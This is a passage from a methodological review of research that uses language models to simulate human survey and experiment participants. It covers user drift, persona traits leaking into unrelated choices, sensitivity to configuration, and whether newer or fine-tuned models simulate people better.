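If raising a persona's agreeableness also changes its politics, a researcher can't tell which of the two affected its answers. Experiments on people avoid this problem through random assignment. Suppose the food bank tosses a coin to decide which of its two letters each nurse receives. The toss doesn't depend on the nurses' income, religion or other traits, so with enough nurses each letter reaches about the same mix of people. According to EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, differences between the groups' answers then reflect the treatment plus random noise.

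This works because the nurses exist before the coin toss. Reading about a hungry family may make a nurse feel more generous, which is the effect the food bank wants to measure, but it can't change her salary or how often she donated last year.

Dana has no salary or history of donations outside the prompt. Her persona gives her age, job, state, housing and politics. The model has to infer anything else that affects her gift from the prompt, including the letter. Perhaps charities mostly send stories about named families to people who have given before. The model might then portray a regular donor when the prompt contains the family letter and an occasional one when it contains the plain letter. The persona would be the same in both prompts, but some of the $1.50 difference would come from comparing two different Danas. This unintended change in who the model portrays, caused by the condition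 it is shown, is called user drift.

### What a price implies

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the problem in an experiment on grocery prices. In the current version of the paper, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 products as its price varied from zero to double the usual price in 11 steps. They also recruited 1,000 people and asked each of them about all 40 products at random prices.

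The people became less willing to buy as prices rose. The simulated customers became more willing at first and then less willing, even without the free products.

Gui and Toubia then had the model fill in other facts about the shopping trip. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand, and a later expiry date. In real shops these things often go together, since expensive shops charge more for everything and many shops mark down food that is about to expire. But the experiment was supposed to change only the price. A simulated customer offered cheap yogurt may in effect be looking at yogurt that expires tomorrow, which could help explain why low prices put the customers off. (Gui and Toubia didn't test whether these particular inferences caused the odd demand curve.)

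They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is currently priced at $4" could mean that someone set the price to $4 or that the price happens to be $4. In the notation of causal inference, the probability of a purchase is P(purchase | do(price)) in the first case and P(purchase | price) in the second, and the two can be very different. If shops charge more for umbrellas when it rains, sales may be highest on the days when prices are highest, even though raising the price on any given day would reduce sales. Training text mostly describes prices as they happened to be, so a model can learn how sales vary with those prices and still mispredict what happens when an experimenter changes the price.

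People make similar inferences about the scenarios in surveys. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about attacking an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy, and others that it wasn't. In the basic version of the experiment, the two groups had different beliefs about all ten background facts the researchers asked about. For example, people who read about a democracy were more likely to think the country had been rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States ten years earlier. Any difference in their support for an attack could come partly from those beliefs.

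But the human respondents stayed the same. A real shopper may suspect that cheap yogurt is old, and a good simulation should reproduce that suspicion. However, GPT-4o-mini's answers about what the shopper paid last month also changed with today's price, which can't affect a past purchase.

### Stating more facts, or explaining the experiment

Stating what should stay fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. When Gui and Toubia added demographic details to the personas, the demand curve improved but was still wrong. For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a rival brand cost $8.26, the same as Coca-Cola's usual price. All 500 simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola when it cost $8.26 or less, and none did when it cost more. Some real shoppers wouldn't notice the rival's price, and others would pay more for Coca-Cola because they like it.

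Adding more details to the prompt can also make the predictions worse. Gui and Toubia built personas from members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, who had answered the same pricing questions, and compared the predicted and actual chances of buying each product at each price. With 14 demographic details, the predictions were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. As they added more traits, the error mostly rose, reaching 19.3 points with 30 details. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. But they added the traits in one fixed order, so which details they added may matter more than how many.

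Dafoe and colleagues tried the same remedy on people, with partial success. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about its religion or location. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract didn't help. The best approach was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. The president either survived an assassination attempt and the country stayed a democracy, or died and the army took over. Because a bullet's path has little to do with a country's religion or wealth, readers had less reason to change their other beliefs.

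Gui and Toubia tried something similar by explaining the experiment to the model. In their revised prompt, they told it that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Predictions improved for every GPT model they tested, by amounts ranging from 1% to more than 60%. With GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53.2 percentage points to 39.7. Both figures are poor, since always guessing a 50% chance of buying could never be off by more than 50 points.

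The revised prompt also did more than explain the randomisation. The original described the model as a customer, while the revised one described it as an expert in predicting customers, which meant it was forecasting customers' choices rather than playing a customer. The revised prompt also gave the price range, from zero to twice the usual price, from which the model could infer the usual price. Any of these changes might have helped.

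Fine-tuning on people's answers about other kinds of products helped much more, reducing GPT-4o-mini's error to 13.4 points with the original prompt and 11.3 with the revised one.

User drift doesn't ruin every simulated experiment. In Hewitt and colleagues' working paper, which Gui and Toubia list among the studies that hid the experimental design from the model, the simulated effects still closely tracked the real ones. They were too large, though, and drift could partly explain why.

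### One persona, two populations

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) turned the pricing result into a general argument in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They imagine an experiment that compares two AI health coaches, using a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. The first coach discusses his exercise habits in technical terms, and the second keeps the conversation general. The model may answer the first coach as a serious athlete, to make the technical conversation coherent, and the second as someone less active. If the simulated user is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone who is easier to please.

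Let A be the coach, Y the user's satisfaction, and L the stated persona. X is everything about the user, including what the persona leaves out. In a randomised experiment on people, the average satisfaction with coach a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L), summed over all kinds of user.

E[Y | A = a, X, L] is how satisfied a particular kind of user is, on average, with coach a. P(X | L) is how common that kind of user is among 30-year-old men, and it doesn't depend on the coach because a coin toss decided who got which one. Both coaches' averages therefore give the same weight to athletes.

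Lin and colleagues argue that a simulation produces a different average:

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L).

Only the weights have changed. P(X | A = a, L) is how common each kind of user is among 30-year-old men *who are talking to coach a*. Outside experiments, people choose their coaches, and athletes are more likely to choose technical ones. A model trained on text about such people can treat a technical conversation as a sign that the user is an athlete. Changing the coach in the prompt then also changes traits the user was supposed to have before they met.

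Here is an invented example, with satisfaction rated out of 10:

| | Technical coach | General coach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' rating | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Other users' rating | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Average if half of each coach's users are athletes | 7.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Average if 80% of the technical coach's users and 20% of the general coach's are athletes | 6.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 |

Every kind of user prefers the technical coach by one point, but the general coach scores 0.2 points higher in the simulation because fewer of its simulated users are athletes, who are harder to please. Lin and colleagues write the true effect as the observed effect minus the bias from this drift in the mix of users. Here, that is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0. If athletes were easier to please than other users, the same drift would make the technical coach look better than it is.

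The formulas describe answers that look as if they came from different populations, and researchers can test for that. The model doesn't need to keep a list of possible users for the formulas to apply.

### Questions whose answers shouldn't change

Lin and colleagues' test borrows the negative control outcome from epidemiology. After the treatment, the researcher asks a question whose answer the treatment couldn't affect in real people. For instance, a health coach can't change a user's race, so if simulated users of one coach report a different mix of races from users of another, the model is portraying different people. The question also has to be sensitive to the differences that matter. The two groups could have the same mix of races but differ in fitness, so a match on race alone wouldn't show that they are alike.

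Lin and colleagues measure the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Suppose a simulated survey gives these answers about party after two different opening statements:

| | Republican | Democrat | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After statement 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After statement 2 | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Absolute difference | 30 points | 25 points | 5 points |

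The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30, so 30% of the answers would have to change to make the two rows match. A distance of 0 means the proportions are identical, and 1 means the two sets have no answers in common.

Lin and colleagues point out that small samples produce some distance by chance. If a persona answered yes or no with equal probability in both conditions, there would be no drift, but the average distance would still be about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five.

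They ran the test in a survey and in conversations with an AI assistant. In the survey, personas defined only by age and sex read a statement in favour of either tighter border security or immigration reform. They then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. In the conversations, simulated users asked for a book or film to try, and the assistant described one either positively or negatively. The users then rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

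The simulated users came from GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Qwen3-30B. Each open-weight model played 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona in each condition. Gemini played ten personas with five trials each, so its results are much noisier.

Answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions across models and tasks. Lin and colleagues suspect that this drift is larger in models better at inferring unstated facts. In the film conversations, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest and oldest models, drifted very little. But Gemma 3 4B drifted the most in the survey, so a greater ability to infer unstated facts can't be the whole explanation.

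Some of the control questions are also better than others. A sentence about border security can't change anyone's race or citizenship, but it might change how a real person describes their ideology or ranks terrorism among the government's priorities. Lin and colleagues used all of these as controls in the survey. A shift in answers about race is therefore stronger evidence of drift than a shift in the average across all the questions.

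### Which details reduce the drift

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues added facts to the personas two at a time. After each treatment, they asked the simulated user about something the persona didn't specify, such as income. They pooled the answers from the two conditions, picked one at random, added it to the persona in both conditions, and ran the experiment again.

Adding the usual demographic details sometimes made the drift worse. In the survey, the distance rose for several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell when they added religion and religious attendance, and fell further when they added answers to questions related to the experiment, such as whether the person thought the country's borders were secure. In the conversations about books and films, the added facts clearly reduced drift for Gemma 4 31B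 but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

Researchers usually add demographic details to a persona to make the silicon sample resemble a population. These results suggest that such details can make the comparison between conditions less fair, even if they make the sample more representative.

The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that drift had distorted the original estimates. Gemini's effect in the survey started near zero and settled there, probably because Google trains it to stay neutral on sensitive subjects. The study didn't compare the effects with effects in people, so the stable estimates could still be wrong.

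The levelling off may have occurred because the added facts determined the answers, rather than because they removed drift. A persona who says that the borders are insecure has nearly answered the question about illegal immigration, so the opening statement has less room to change the answer. Similarly, facts about the persona's political views make its party and ideology easier to guess in both conditions, which would reduce the distance on those control questions. This is a milder form of the circularity in a persona who "shares money with strangers".

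### Changing one trait of a persona

When researchers use the persona as the treatment, they want to change one trait and keep the others the same. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. In one example, the model chooses a phone case for a persona who likes either variable or stable outcomes. The two cases, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter, have the same price, fit and grip. Changing the persona's attitude to risk also changed the model's choice of colour.

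Ren and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a persona with a taste for risk and asked them to choose things like wallpaper and notification sounds. The models picked the bolder option more often than they did with a cautious persona, by 10 to 80 percentage points depending on the model. Even the most capable models in the study showed this shift.

The models seem to rely on associations between traits. In another test, Ren and colleagues put 16 examples of other people's choices in the prompt. When the examples reversed the usual association, such as by showing people who like risk choosing muted colours, the shift also reversed in four of five open-weight models. It roughly disappeared in the fifth, Gemma 2 27B.

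If the prompt doesn't mention colour, the model hasn't contradicted the prompt by changing the persona's colour preference. So Ren and colleagues added a sentence about colour to the persona. One version stated a definite preference, such as for muted finishes, and another said the person had no consistent leaning. They also tested whether changing a person's patience affected their preference for devices that make a sound. They counted a test case as shifting if the probability of choosing an option changed by more than 15 percentage points when the supposedly unrelated trait changed.

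When the persona had a definite preference, between 0% and 3.6% of the 477 test cases shifted, depending on which of five open-weight models played the persona. When the persona was described as having no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% shifted. The 477 cases use only 40 different question texts, so they provide less independent evidence than 477 different questions would. But the result was similar on 160 newly written questions about colours, sounds and layouts, with one of the models replaced. When the persona had no preference, 51% to 81% of these questions shifted.

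A person with no colour preference might still take the tangerine case 80% of the time because it is listed first. The test only requires that this figure stay the same whether or not the person likes risk.

Giving personas definite preferences is a poor substitute for this kind of control. If the persona strongly prefers muted finishes, the model can pass the test by choosing pewter every time. But a realistic sample has to include people who don't care about the colour of their phone case. Stating a colour preference could also weaken the effect the researcher wanted. With one of the two preferences in each pair, Qwen3-32B showed only 82% of the original effect on choices about risk or patience.

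#### How a brochure's colour changed an investment

An irrelevant shift like this can affect the result a researcher cares about. Ren and colleagues asked the five models to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one on behalf of people with high or low tolerance for risk. The personas had no colour preference. Each fund had a vivid or muted brochure, and the prompt said the colours were assigned at random.

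When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, changing the persona's attitude to risk raised its chance of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points. With the colours swapped, the effect was 69.5 points. The returns were the same in both versions, so the colour of the brochure changed the estimated effect of risk tolerance by 25.5 points. The gap was large in three of the five models and either close to zero or slightly reversed in the other two.

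Averaging over both colour arrangements cancels some of the error, but for four of the models the average was still less than 90% of the estimate from brochures without colours. Telling the models to ignore the colours didn't help enough either. Explaining which parts of an experiment are random, as Gui and Toubia recommend, may therefore work for only some prompts.

#### Why asking the model didn't reveal it

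Researchers often check a persona by asking the model about it. At least 97% of the time, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 2 27B correctly answered that the investor had no colour preference. The brochure's colour didn't change how risky they rated the funds, but it still made a large difference to their investment choices. Across five models and 160 new questions, in 515 of the 800 combinations, the model was at least 90% accurate in reporting the lack of preference but still shifted its choices.

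The two questions make the model use different parts of the prompt. To report the colour preference, it needs only the sentence that says there isn't one. To choose a phone case, it has to compare the options, and it draws again on the description of the person's attitude to risk. A definite colour preference overrides the influence of that description, but a statement of no preference doesn't, because it favours neither option.

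Ren and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of its text. They stopped the models from using the description of the varied trait while processing the options and the question. The unwanted shifts fell by 72% to 88%, and the models still reported the neutral preference correctly at least 97.7% of the time. But on average only 3% of the intended effect remained. Blocking attention to the trait description isn't a practical fix, because the models use it both for choices that should depend on the trait and for choices that shouldn't.

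In Lin and colleagues' negative controls, the simulated user mostly reports facts and opinions. These controls could miss some drift if reports can stay stable while choices change. A researcher could also include an irrelevant choice, such as the colour of a phone case.

### Traits that go together in people

One could reply that traits also go together in real people. For example, Ren and colleagues cite research linking sensation seeking to musical taste. A simulation in which people who love risk had exactly average tastes in everything else might be less realistic than one in which their tastes differed from the average.

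This doesn't justify drift caused by a treatment. Athletes may well prefer technical coaches, but when a coin toss assigns the coaches, any difference in how many athletes each coach gets is due to chance. Nor does it justify the shifts that occur when the person is described as having no preference. Someone who doesn't care about colour should choose colours in the same way whether or not they like risk.

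When the persona leaves out the other traits, the reply is stronger, but whether it succeeds depends on what the researcher wants to know. The researcher might be asking how agreeable nurses differ from disagreeable ones, including everything that tends to come with agreeableness, or how agreeableness alone affects a nurse's gift.

Suppose that agreeableness itself adds $0.80 to a gift, and that going to church adds $3. Suppose also that 70% of agreeable nurses go to church but only 30% of disagreeable ones do. On average, agreeable nurses then give

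0.80 + (0.70 − 0.30) × 3 = $2.00 more.

The two groups differ by $2.00, while the effect of agreeableness alone is $0.80. If the model changes only agreeableness, the simulated difference will be $0.80. If it also gives the agreeable and disagreeable personas the right rates of churchgoing, the difference will be $2.00. But if it exaggerates the link by portraying 90% of agreeable nurses and 10% of disagreeable ones as churchgoers, the difference will be $3.20, which is wrong as an estimate of either quantity.

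Comparing two personas could answer the question about group differences if traits are associated in the model as they are in people. There is reason to expect the model to exaggerate these associations, since attitudes were about twice as closely tied to ideology in Park and colleagues' demographic personas as in people. Ren and colleagues say that the associations they found in models aren't evidence about people.

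Isolating the trait's own effect from such a contrast is much harder. The researcher would have to hold churchgoing and every other relevant trait fixed, and neither adding details nor declaring a trait neutral does this reliably. Stating that both nurses go to church would remove one difference, but the model could still portray them as differing in other ways.

For some traits, it isn't clear what holding everything else fixed would mean. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judged a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Stating how good a worker the applicant was made people's assumptions about the two women more similar, but people still differed in how poor they assumed each woman's childhood had been. The researchers found it hard to imagine any process that would assign race at random and leave a person's background unchanged. Changing the name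 in a prompt therefore tests the effect of the name and whatever the model associates with it, not the effect of race alone.

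## How much do results depend on the model and the other settings?

After writing the persona and the treatment, a researcher still has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt format and how many questions to ask at a time. A full set of such choices is called a configuration. Many configurations are equally defensible, and they can produce opposite answers to the same question.

### One question, 252 configurations

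Cummins measured how much the choice matters in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. The first of two studies used data from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve. The other asks how positive a person's gut feelings are toward African-Americans and toward European-Americans, and takes the difference. Cummins had language models play the same 85 people while varying four things:

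- the model, out of nine from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek
- the reasoning effort (low or high) for four of the models, and the temperature (four values) for the other five
- the persona, which contained nothing, age and gender, or a fuller description
- whether the model answered everything in one call, one questionnaire per call, or one question per call

That makes (4 × 2 + 5 × 4) × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations. Cummins judged them on whether they ranked the 85 people correctly, produced answers with the right distribution, and reproduced the correlation between the two questionnaires.

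| Criterion | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people's own scores, just world | | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with people's own scores, gut feelings | | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the human distribution, just world | 0.05 | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from the human distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.07 on average |
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

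(The human distances compare two random halves of the sample. A distance of 0.19 means that answers would have to move by 19% of the scale, on average, for the distributions to match.)

Small changes in settings could greatly affect the results. With full descriptions and one question per call, GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.24 at temperature 1, the most accurate estimate of all. The same setup gave 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, and −0.18 at 1.5.

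Some of this variation is chance, because 85 people is a small sample. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.26, the estimates would still range from about −0.05 to 0.5. The human correlation is uncertain too. When Cummins split the people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, nearly as much as the 0.26 by which the simulations missed the human figure. But chance doesn't explain a range from −0.40 to 0.78. The range was just as wide among configurations at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answers every time.

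A configuration that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the questionnaires (r = 0.24). Matching the distribution on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to matching it on the other (r = 0.12). The criteria didn't always conflict, since ranking and distribution improved together on the just-world scale. But the climate prompts that made answers more realistic also made effects less accurate, so a researcher can't tune a simulation on one quantity and expect the others to improve too.

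Each configuration was compared with half of the human sample as a guide to the other half. The configuration that beat the human half most often used GPT-5-nano and gave it no information about the person. It also put the two questionnaires in separate calls, so nothing should have linked a simulated participant's two scores. Its success was probably luck, because some of 252 attempts will succeed by chance.

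Testing the best configuration on people who weren't used to choose it exposes this kind of luck. Cummins chose the configuration that came closest to the human correlation in one half of the sample, with an estimate of 0.169 against 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration estimated −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357.

### Reaching a preferred result

Suppose two psychologists disagree about whether belief in a just world correlates positively or negatively with a preference for one's gut-feeling favourites. Each could find a configuration among the 252 that supports their view and defend it in print. Neither has to cheat to do this, because a researcher who gets a strange result may reasonably suspect the prompt, adjust it and run the simulation again, and will tend to stop once the result looks right.

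Psychologists know this problem from human studies, where an analyst can drop outliers or add control variables until an effect appears. The participants' answers stay the same in those studies, but a researcher running a simulation can also replace the answers, within minutes and at little cost. Readers then see only the last version. Cummins therefore advises researchers to state the criterion before they start and to publish the results of all plausible configurations.

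The second study did the same with published work. In their study of correlations, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each of 11 facts about a survey respondent, such as church attendance or party, from the other ten. They then checked whether facts that were correlated in the human data were also correlated in the simulated data. Cummins repeated this for 500 respondents with 66 configurations, of which 53 gave usable results. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For the original GPT-3 data, it was 0.72.

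The 0.84 deserves some suspicion. It rests on complete answers for fewer than 100 respondents, because models often refused to guess someone's race, age or gender. Among the configurations with complete answers for at least 100 respondents, the best score was 0.78. The 0.84 came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, with a persona written as a short narrative. In the first study, the same model at the same temperature, with full descriptions, did worse than nearly three-quarters of the configurations at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires.

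Other researchers haven't found one best setting either. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave three models a real person's answers to one personality or values questionnaire and had them fill in another. Raising the temperature above the default made the simulated correlations less accurate in all three.

Lee and Wang also found that results can depend on which questionnaire goes into the persona. In people, the correlation between empathy and conscientiousness is the same whichever comes first. When Qwen 3.8 27B received the empathy answers and filled in the conscientiousness scale, the correlation was 0.63, but when the scales were swapped, it was −0.41. This was the largest difference among 27 pairs, and each figure comes from only 40 personas, but a researcher who tested only one direction would not have detected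 it.

#### Turning probabilities into answers

Results can also change with how a researcher turns the model's output into answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text. To get one answer per simulated participant, a researcher can round the average, take the most likely point or draw a point at random.

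Each method received a score from 0 to 1 on five comparisons with a human sample, including the distributions of answers and the correlations between questions. Jev 1.13, the best of the 14 models, scored 0.68 overall with rounding, 0.79 with the most likely point and 0.70 with random draws, all from the same probabilities. In all 14 models, random draws brought the distributions closer to the human ones but made the correlations less accurate. Drawing each answer separately adds realistic variety, but it also breaks the links between one person's answers.

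### Stable results can still be wrong

Repeating a simulation with the same configuration can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, so getting the same result from several runs doesn't show that the result is correct.

*Consistently Wrong*, a research network's blog post (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a direct test by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produced 21 synthetic datasets, and an online panel provided three human samples. Together these contain 11,648 observations of 123 variables.

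The researchers generated simulated participants in three ways and checked how consistently the results repeated from wave to wave:

| Source of the data | Average pass rate for consistency |
|---|---|
| One prompt produces a whole batch | 0.59 |
| The model builds participants one after another | 0.75 |
| The model first writes a diverse set of personas, then expands it | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

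The third method was almost as repeatable as surveying people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the methods that improved consistency improved agreement much less. Demographics and broad preferences were the most repeatable, while product perceptions and relationships between variables, which market researchers usually want to know, were less so.

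Three weeks is also a short time. A company can change the model behind a commercial service without notice, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed markedly on several tasks within months.

### Too little response to meaning

Temperature and prompt format change what a study concludes about people, though they shouldn't. A model can also make the opposite error and give the same answer when the meaning of the question has changed.

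Schröder and colleagues took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research, in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed a few words in each so that the text looked much the same but meant something different. A total of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. Here are some of the results for people and GPT-4o-mini:

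| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly *neighbor* → *mosquito* gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
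| Finding a briefcase and looking for its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps for *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini gave running a marathon to win a moral rating close to the worst possible. It rated setting traps less harshly when the traps were for rats, but still rated it as unacceptable.

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, but it moved GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. A researcher who had validated any of these models on the original scenarios would have greatly overestimated how well it predicted people's ratings of the reworded ones.

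Many of the reworded scenarios are odd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth. A model might take "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. Ordinary experiments rarely depend on such wording, and GPT-4o-mini did respond when Li and Ji reversed the argument of a climate message. The models in this test are also old or small by current standards. A current model would very likely notice that the prisoners are guilty, so the failure would probably be smaller in current models.

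A milder version does persist in newer models. Questionnaires often include reversed statements, such as "I usually resist new ideas" in a scale that measures openness to change. People who agree with the ordinary statements tend to disagree with the reversed ones. In the Lithuanian survey that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used, people's average answers to the two kinds of statement differed by 2.00 points, but for the typical text-generating model the gap was 1.20. Some of that is because the models tend to choose answers near the middle of the scale. But Microsoft-Decision-1, a decision model that the researchers tested in October 2026, had a gap of only 0.21. Its average answer to the statement about resisting new ideas was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people, as if the statement had said the opposite.

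Another way to test whether models use meaning is to compare them with a method that has no knowledge of the topic. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) did this with two surveys about automated vehicles. Its baselines predicted missing answers only from how similar the questions were, as measured by sentence embeddings, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Three language models generally did better, but on one of the surveys the baselines matched them when only about 20% of the human answers were available. A language model's accuracy on that survey is therefore weak evidence that it used any knowledge of how people think about vehicles.

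### Do newer models do better?

Most of the evidence on simulated participants comes from models that companies have since replaced. The newest models Cummins tested were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and Schröder and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o-mini and models built on Llama 3.1. Current models are far better at most other tasks, so readers might naturally expect these problems to be gone.

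The largest comparison found no such improvement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 47 text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play 100 Lithuanian employees answering 68 questions about their work. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, and in 8 of 10 product lines the newest release scored lower than its predecessor. Five of those drops were larger than sampling noise, and no line had a gain that large.

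Three of the ten lines also switched to a model of a different size. The table gives the changes in the other seven, first in the overall score and then without its noisiest part, which measures how far attitudes affect performance at work through engagement:

| Releases compared | Change in score | Without the noisiest part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
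| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.8 Flash | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Grok 4.3 → 4.7 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B → 3.8 Max | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| GLM 5.2 → 5.3 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

Most of the changes are small once the noisy part is removed. The test also covers only one survey in one country, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have made the newest ones perform worse. The score also can't separate the best models from people. When the researchers scored everything against the 100 employees alone, a second group of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 and the best model 0.84. So the results are good evidence that upgrading the model doesn't reliably improve a simulation, but weaker evidence that newer models are worse.

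The newer models' answers also varied less. Their typical spread was 46% of the human spread, compared with 56% for the older models. Park and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-4o. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that assistants are poor at imitating people with strong views because companies train them to give moderate answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

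In two smaller comparisons, too, newer models weren't reliably better. Lee and Wang tested three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models on 14 pairs of questionnaires. The two older models got the direction of the correlation right in 13 pairs and the newest in 10. The difference is only three pairs, but the newest model also had the largest average error.

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's clicks with those of 3,431 people in 12 real studies, which asked where they would click first on a website, app or diagram. GPT-4.1's clicks were distributed significantly differently from people's in 53% of the tasks. Switching to GPT-5.2, with or without reasoning, did not noticeably improve the match, and neither did changing the personas or the sampling settings. All three researchers work for a company that sells tools for studying human users, which gives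 them a reason to welcome this result.

None of these three comparisons measured treatment effects. A better model has greatly improved predictions of those effects at least once. In Lippert and colleagues' test, GPT-4 forecast an experiment's results well and GPT-3.5 hardly at all. Predicting an effect takes knowledge and judgment, which improve as models do. Reproducing the spread of human opinion also requires a model to give answers it would normally treat as mistaken or extreme, and companies have little reason to train models to do that.

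Asking a model to reason before it answers has mixed results too. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that it made the distribution of answers less like people's, across model families and sizes. But when Kolluri and colleagues tried it on social science experiments, the distributions improved by about 20% for two small open models and 3% for GPT-4o. In the climate experiments, the improvement was in the effects.

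### Do specially trained models do better?

If general progress doesn't help, training on human answers might. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments on nationally representative American samples. They fine-tuned two small models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The measure was the average distance between the simulated and human distributions in each condition:

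| Prediction | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess over the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 |
| Limit set by noise in the human data | 0.125 |

Before training, the small model did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale. After training, it did 26% better than before and 13% better than GPT-4o, or 6% better when GPT-4o was given a few examples.

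After training, the model's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. This drop is predictable, since guesses near the average keep individual errors low but don't capture the spread of people's answers.

The gains were much larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Training Llama 3 8B on three-quarters of the conditions reduced its distance for the remaining ones by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. This could be useful to a charity that has tested ten letters and wants to predict the effect of an eleventh. But most letters have similar effects, so reusing the answers to the first ten might do nearly as well. Kolluri and colleagues compare their model with a uniform guess, not with this simpler method. Their measure also scores each condition separately, so it doesn't show whether the predicted treatment effects became more accurate.

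#### Centaur

The most ambitious trained model is Centaur. Binz and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. In one test it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Centaur explains from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in human data, depending on the task.

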